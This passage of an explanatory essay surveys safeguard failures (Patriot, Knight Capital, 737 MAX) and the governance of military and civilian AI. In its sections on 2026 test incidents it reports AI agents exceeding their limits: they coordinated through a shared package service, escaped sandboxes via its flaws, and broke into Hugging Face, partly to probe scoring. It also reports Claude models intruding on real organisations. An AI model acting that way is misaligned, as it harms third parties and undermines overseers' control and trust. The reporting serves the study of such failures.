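On 2 April another Patriot killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre, who wrote the report on robot swarms that Crogan criticised, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders kept launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When a false missile track appeared, probably because several radars were interfering with each other, a commander ordered the launchers to be ready. He had not ordered anyone to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers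 were ready. The standby precaution and the automatic mode each had a purpose, but nobody had worked out what would happen when they were combined.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, giving the system millions of opportunities for error.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest share traders in the United States. On 1 August 2012, its software turned 212 small customer orders into millions. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, records more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 every second.

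The failure began with a piece of old code:

1. Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg years earlier but left its code on the servers. The function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when these had filled it.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades. As Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains, nobody retested the old code after the move.
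3. In July 2012 programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers, and no second person checked his work.
4. On 1 August orders for the new programme reached the eighth server and turned on Power Peg. The server could no longer recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

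Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that mentioned Power Peg. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff saw that something was wrong but did not know the cause. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. The old code then began to run on those servers too.

Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), or about $10 million a minute. Its new program worked on seven servers, and the trouble came from the program's interaction with code that people had forgotten. The critic Nicholas Carr, writing for Edge, instead blames a bug in the new program and calls the episode a preview of the dangers of autonomous software. The failure was close to what Perrow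 described, but it would have been easy to contain. A program that stopped all trading once Knight's losses or holdings passed a fixed limit would have worked even if nobody knew about Power Peg. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards of this kind and failing to review the controls it had.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, and these tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that turned part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two such sensors.

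On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to his first officer.

Boeing had tested what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the simulator tests had not included the sensor failure that would cause it. That failure also triggered a stall warning and false readings of speed and altitude, so the pilots had to make sense of several alarms at once. Their manual did not mention MCAS. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because the software made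 it depend on an optional display.

Some people had seen warning signs. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. The Lion Air plane had the same trouble on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the tail's electric motor, and they landed safely, but their written report left out important details.

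After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, but let the fleet keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Its pilots had used the switch that saved the earlier flight, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

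MCAS did what its specification required on both flights. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers for assuming that reliable parts make a safe system. Boeing's redesign changed how MCAS interacts with the sensors and the pilot. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot overpower the pilot.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

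In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. The agents could get software packages through an internal service instead of from public websites. OpenAI assumed this would keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but they all shared the package service, which had internet access. The service, which OpenAI had added partly as a safeguard, therefore connected machines that were supposed to be separate.

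Agents used the service to leave notes for each other, and later exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report show how often staff had seen signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
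|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The significance did not become clear to leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and agents had gained control of it | Staff rebuilt it and closed the known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
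| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert reported unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI also had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The older version may not have done as well, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

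Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had unintentionally impossible tasks. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

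The agents also influenced one another. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems, but after another agent posted "GO", it treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed this influence, just as testing each Patriot procedure alone would have missed the danger of combining them.

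The test's scoring may have contributed. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying a Fortune report, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two colleagues, who noted that an agent that admitted defeat received the same failing mark as one caught cheating. If success scores 1 and failure 0, an agent with a probability p of cheating unnoticed can expect a score of p from cheating and 0 from admitting defeat. Cheating therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

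Hugging Face noticed the attack because so many attempts came at once, some of them clumsy. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that when staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, they were blocked by safety restrictions meant to hinder attackers. This delayed the staff, who switched to an open model that they could adapt and run themselves.

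### A connection nobody checked

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that built the tests, both believed the test machines had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. Anthropic's instructions also told the models that everything was a simulation. Claude models treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

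The three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 continued even after its reasoning identified a real company's systems. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation, and 15 outside systems ran its code. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this may mean newer models behave better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

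After OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Nobody had noticed the intrusions at the time, including the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 96% chance of finding none of them.

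Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported in September that the company's search had missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then used software to scan about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Someone could have tried to open a public website from a test machine before the tests began, so complexity is not the only possible explanation for this failure. Anthropic lists careful checks of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

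### Rare combination or predictable result?

OpenAI attributes its incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November and calls the incident "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

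Under Perrow's theory, both descriptions can be partly right. Anyone could have predicted that persistent agents, trained to find weaknesses and sharing a service with internet access, would eventually find some way out, even if nobody could have predicted the route from an impossible task to Hugging Face's servers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents during tests more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed attacks and that no court has ruled on the claims. If the figure is right, such failures were not rare, although this particular combination may have been.

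The agents also differ from the valves at Three Mile Island because they search for flaws. Estimates of how rarely faults coincide by chance do not apply to a system that looks for them. Suppose that escaping from a sandbox requires three separate flaws, and that a random attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting each. An attempt would hit all three by chance only once in a billion times. An agent that can find the flaws one at a time, keeping its progress, needs about 3,000 attempts on average. The message board made this easier, since one agent could start where another had stopped.

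These cases don't show that every safeguard must fail. They are well known because something went wrong, so we cannot tell from them how often similar safeguards hold. In most of them, people can name an affordable measure that would have prevented the accident, such as a trading limit at Knight, a second sensor for MCAS or a halt on 27 June at OpenAI. Such measures are easier to identify afterwards. On-call staff may see hundreds of meaningless alerts, and each unnecessary halt wastes time and money. But a company that always continues after an unexplained alert has decided to accept the risk, even if it could not have foreseen the accident.

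### What AI developers lack

Some organisations have kept failures rare for decades. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. The last was the *Thresher*, which sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy then created a programme called SUBSAFE, and no submarine certified under it has sunk. SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to surface if water gets in, and inspectors demand documentary evidence for every part that affects either.

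Airlines have a similarly strong record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the NTSB investigates crashes without needing the airline's consent. But a system with a good record can still have hidden dangers. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that planes and helicopters had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years.

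AI developers lack the stable technology that these organisations have, since each new model can fail in new ways. The models' training is also hard to watch. Financiarul reports that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to monitor them. The people in charge may see scores rise without seeing how the models achieve them.

They have also been slower to let people stop work. A sailor could halt flights over a lost tool, but OpenAI's responders found the message board in June and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive an alert of the highest severity should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a clear improvement and fast enough for an attack that lasts days, but Knight would have lost about $300 million in half an hour at the rate it was losing money.

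Independent investigators have less power in AI than in aviation. OpenAI could redact METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, and it limited the investigation to a period that excluded the earlier incidents in training. In October, METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its models using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

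Developers can reduce coupling without waiting for better theories or new laws. They can start fewer agents at a time, so staff can read the first results before launching the rest. They can also give each agent its own copy of the package service. Agents would then have no shared place to leave notes, even if nobody had foreseen that they would try to.

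## Can human control over military AI be guaranteed?

People were officially in charge when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Military rules still rely mainly on a responsible person to control AI weapons, but governments disagree about what that person must be able to do. Reports from recent wars suggest that a person can approve every attack while having very little control.

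### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has chosen.

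Designers of both kinds of weapon must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, also requires tests showing that a weapon works reliably under realistic conditions. Its directive calls for "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a software vendor's summary. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. In 2023 the department set up a working group from several of its offices for these reviews, Breaking Defense reported.

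The directive gives no figure for how reliable a weapon must be. If a weapon completed 100 test engagements without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

The directive also doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who has to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. The directive doesn't explain which levels of judgment are appropriate either, an omission the Arms Control Association found in both the 2012 and 2023 versions. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify this. American officials defend the flexible wording because a person who launches a torpedo and one who runs an air defence battery need to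 make different decisions at different times. That is reasonable, but the flexibility makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including, according to DefenseScoop (2023), operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks. High-level officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic considers this waiver one of the directive's loopholes, since such needs are common in war.

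The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* is also limited in scope. Both the original 2012 directive and the 2023 version exclude unarmed drones and cyber weapons. A reconnaissance drone that marks tanks on a shared map therefore falls outside the directive, even if artillery crews fire at whatever it marks.

### Has the policy changed?

The department did not rewrite the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). That deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions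 need an update.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the new text as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate the actions under current practice. The text also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

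On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots. The command is still a proposal. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives October 2027 as the target date, and in December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners had set nearer deadlines.

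The Pentagon has few staff to apply its existing principles for responsible AI. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten positions. A written duty to monitor has little effect if nobody is assigned to do it, though ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage.

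### Three readings of meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It caught on partly because governments could support it while meaning different things by it.

On the strictest reading of human control, a person must examine each target and approve each attack. Requiring this would outlaw guns that ships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. A looser reading lets a commander exercise control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended a version of this since 2021. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, and require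 that people can supervise the weapon and switch it off.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a third reading in 2018, with two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and its actions must trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

Suppose an army arms the reconnaissance drone and orders it to attack tanks inside a four-kilometre square for half an hour. On the strict reading, nobody controls the drone, because nobody approves each target. On the ICRC's reading, someone might control it, provided the recall button works. On the philosophers' reading, the commander has lost control if the drone can't distinguish a tank from a tractor half buried in snow, even if she presses the fire button herself, because the drone's behaviour doesn't respond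 to her reason for attacking.

American officials prefer the word "judgment" to "control" because a commander can exercise good judgment in choosing a weapon, such as a cruise missile, that she won't steer after launch. But by judging in advance, she controls only what she can foresee at launch, and she has more to foresee when the weapon searches for targets on its own.

### Fourteen years of talks in Geneva

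The ICRC and others want these ideas in a treaty. Diplomats have discussed them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war, giving treaty supporters a precedent.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set a 2026 deadline for starting treaty negotiations, urged delegates in a video message to move toward a legally binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters) reports that around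 100 states support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to reach a binding agreement more narrowly to Russia.

After negotiating all night, the delegates agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) quotes the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, who called the mandate a "concrete result" that would help settle which weapons to ban and which to regulate. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published its letter calling for a ban in 2015. He complained that states had decided to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

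Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five European countries that fear Russia have since left it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove a drone's need for an operator's approval overnight. Even so, a treaty could influence which weapons companies sell and which orders officers consider lawful.

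### Twenty seconds to approve a name

A rule that a person must approve every attack might have changed little in Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described two systems that Israeli forces used there. Gospel recommended buildings to attack. Lavender, trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

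Six anonymous intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. A check of several hundred names had found it right about 90% of the time. Officers then treated its output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant.

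The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians case by case. No independent investigator has published an examination of the software or its records, so outsiders can't tell how often the 20-second check occurred. In both accounts, people, not the software, approved the attacks.

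Lack of time is the simplest reason such a person may have little control. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour a name, she would need more than 2,300 shifts. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that people had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza in a year and that a machine now produced 100 in a day. An army that wants to use all of those targets has to hire many more reviewers or spend less time reviewing each target.

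A check can also test the wrong thing. Confirming that a target is male might reveal that the software has linked a militant's phone to his wife, but it wouldn't reveal that the target is a civilian man who shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone.

### Trusting the machine

Even with enough time, people tend to rely on a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that warned them of most problems. When the aid gave no warning, the students using it noticed about 59% of the problems, compared with about 97% for students who never had an aid.

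Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09, later ran an experiment with Lauren Kahn in which 9,000 people in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human adviser. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the excess trust levelled off among those who knew most. So training can help, which is why the empty positions in the Pentagon's education team matter for human control.

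Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If a reviewer catches only 20 of the wrong ones and approves everything else, 80 of her 980 approvals are mistakes. Her review lowers the error rate from 10% to about 8%.

A human operator may catch few of a machine's errors because her evidence comes from the same machine. If a sergeant sees only a drone's blurred picture with the word "tank" beside it, he has nothing to compare the label with. In September 1983, when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov could check the report against other information. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm. His judgment controlled the outcome because he had information the satellite system lacked and a few minutes to use it.

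Accurate information doesn't always prevent human error. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending toward them. An automatic rule against firing at climbing aircraft might have saved the airliner. This supports letting machines restrain people in some cases, although the same rule could stop a crew from defending itself against an attacker that climbs before it dives.

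### How a flash war could start

The problem gets worse when both sides automate. Scharre, whose report on swarms Crogan criticised, based his warning of a "flash war" on the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% that day, before they recovered most of the loss within the hour.

In 2011, two booksellers accidentally showed how automated systems can drive each other to extremes. Both used software to price a textbook on the genetics of flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's, perhaps because its owner didn't have the book and planned to buy it from the rival. Together, the two rules multiplied the price by about 1.268 each round. At that rate, a 100-dollar book costs more than 23 million dollars after 52 rounds, and the real price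 passed 23 million before anyone noticed.

If one side answers an attack with a times as many weapons and its enemy answers with b times as many, each exchange multiplies the fighting by a × b. A single accidental shot can grow into a battle if this product is above 1, but the fighting dies away if it is below 1. One side can therefore calm the fighting alone by keeping its own responses small enough, but it has to guess the enemy's multiplier, and if it guesses wrong, it may lose its forces by holding back.

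No flash war has happened, but in a war game that the RAND Corporation reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous forces on several sides led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game is weak evidence about real wars. Governments could still agree on hotlines and on zones where neither side uses automatic responses, much as they already have agreements to prevent incidents at sea. They could do this without first settling what human control means.

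### Drones that lose their operators

The war in Ukraine has given armies a practical reason to remove the operator. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties there. Most have needed a pilot, who controls them over a radio link that both sides jam. Some drones now carry software that steers them for the last few hundred metres. The pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone continues towards it even if the link fails.

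Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that once needed five to ten drones per hit would need one or two. Commanders who are short of drones and pilots will find it hard to refuse that gain.

A person still chooses the target in these attacks, so the American directive would probably classify the drones as semi-autonomous. But once the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack if a child walks up to the vehicle, just as a gunner can't recall a shell. A drone that searches for its own targets after losing contact would be a larger change. According to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but aren't yet widely used.

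### Can a developer set limits?

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to limit military use through its contract. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains that Anthropic objected to two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance of people in the United States violates fundamental rights. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay within the law would not have given Anthropic the limit it wanted.

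When talks failed, Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect government systems from sabotage. He formally issued it on 3 March under two laws, and the company challenged each action in a different court.

| Date in 2026 | Court or party | Step |
|---|---|---|
| August | District court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic |
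| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Three judges upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic | Asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government | Urged the full court to refuse |

In the Washington ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the grounds that the law does not cover "a contractor's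 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon is right to worry about software that may refuse an order in the middle of a battle, because an army can't plan around it. But if officers can't predict when a model will refuse, they also have reason to doubt that they can predict what it will attack, which supports Anthropic's caution. Officers could avoid surprise refusals by not giving the model tasks that the contract excludes, though this wouldn't settle the argument over who decides what the model may be used for.

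By late November the second designation was still in force. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government argues the case raises no broad legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

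So far, a developer can refuse to sell AI without limits on its use, but refusing may be expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and contractors who use Claude in government work face legal risks until the company wins in court. The June memorandum extends beyond Anthropic. It tells agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, and to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" AI that national security agencies rely on. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that such treatment would discourage developers from adding safeguards at all. A customer can also avoid one supplier's limits by buying from another that does not impose them.

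### Control before the trigger

Two scholars think most of these efforts to secure control are misdirected. In a 2020 article, Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist whose questions Heffernan took up, distinguished hitting a target accurately from identifying it accurately. A missile may hit the exact house its operator chose and kill a family because an analyst was wrong about who lived there. Better guidance makes the strike more precise but doesn't correct the analyst's mistake. Armies decide who counts as an enemy when they choose data, labels and rules, often long before an operator sees a name on a screen.

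The political theorist Elke Schwarz argued in 2021 that an army can't get independent judgment simply by adding a human operator to a machine. Operators learn to see the world in the system's terms, as scores and objects to process, and its speed makes hesitation look like a fault. On this view, meaningful human control depends on moral judgment, but the system removes most of the conditions operators need to exercise it.

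Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, fits both criticisms. They said that lowering the score at which the software marked someone as a militant produced more targets. Whoever chose that threshold had more influence over who died than an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name. An army could test how many civilians each threshold would mark, record which one it chose, and require a senior commander to sign for that choice. Directive 3000.09 would not require any of this for a system like Lavender, which recommends targets for people to attack and isn't a weapon under the directive's definition.

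The criticism has limits as a guide to AI. Armies misidentified targets and reduced people to numbers long before they used machine learning. In Vietnam, for example, American officers measured progress by counting bodies. Neither scholar offers a test that would tell an engineer when control is good enough. But their argument is a reason for governments to inspect the decisions that determine what the operator's screen shows, as well as the screen itself.

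### What missile defences have shown

The best case for military autonomy is for machines with a narrow job. Since 1980 American warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds, so a person who had to approve each burst would usually be too late. The crew instead exercises control beforehand by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode, and can turn it off afterwards.

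Israel's Iron Dome shows how such limits can protect civilians. It calculates where a rocket will land, and operators need not fire an interceptor at one that will fall in an empty field. The target is an object whose path radar can measure directly, so nobody has to infer a person's intentions from telephone records.

Narrow systems can still fail. In February 1991 the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode. It fired at the cloud and hit the battleship. The Patriot shootings were deadlier. Controlling such systems means that the crew limits in advance the harm an error can do, for instance by keeping friendly ships out of the firing arc.

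The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons might behave better than soldiers in some attacks. A robot doesn't panic or seek revenge, and it can wait to be shot at before it fires, because losing it costs only money. This could save people at a checkpoint, where frightened soldiers sometimes kill drivers who misunderstand a signal. Arkin's argument depends on the robot recognising civilians, which no army has publicly demonstrated in the confusion of a real battle. Replacing soldiers with robots would also remove the soldier's freedom to refuse, which Crogan wanted to keep.

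The limits that make Phalanx governable become weaker as a weapon moves from defence to attack. A drone that searches a town for fighters has to judge people by their appearance and behaviour, and its operator may be many kilometres away, on a link the enemy is jamming. An army could still restrict an attack drone to a stretch of sea with no fishing boats, or to large armoured vehicles on an evacuated front, and add a timer that no update or enemy signal can extend. Ordinary software can enforce the boundary and the timer, and engineers might prove that it does so under stated assumptions. Someone still has to check that the front is empty of civilians before launch, and keep checking afterwards, because engineers can't prove that.

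Even purely defensive systems now face pressure for faster approval. A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and for interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Delay is dangerous because a base without defences can lose people to a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. But haste is also risky, as the Patriot's unresolved classification errors showed.

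## Can the companies and governments that build civilian AI be steered?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem cars would cause was dust from untarred roads.

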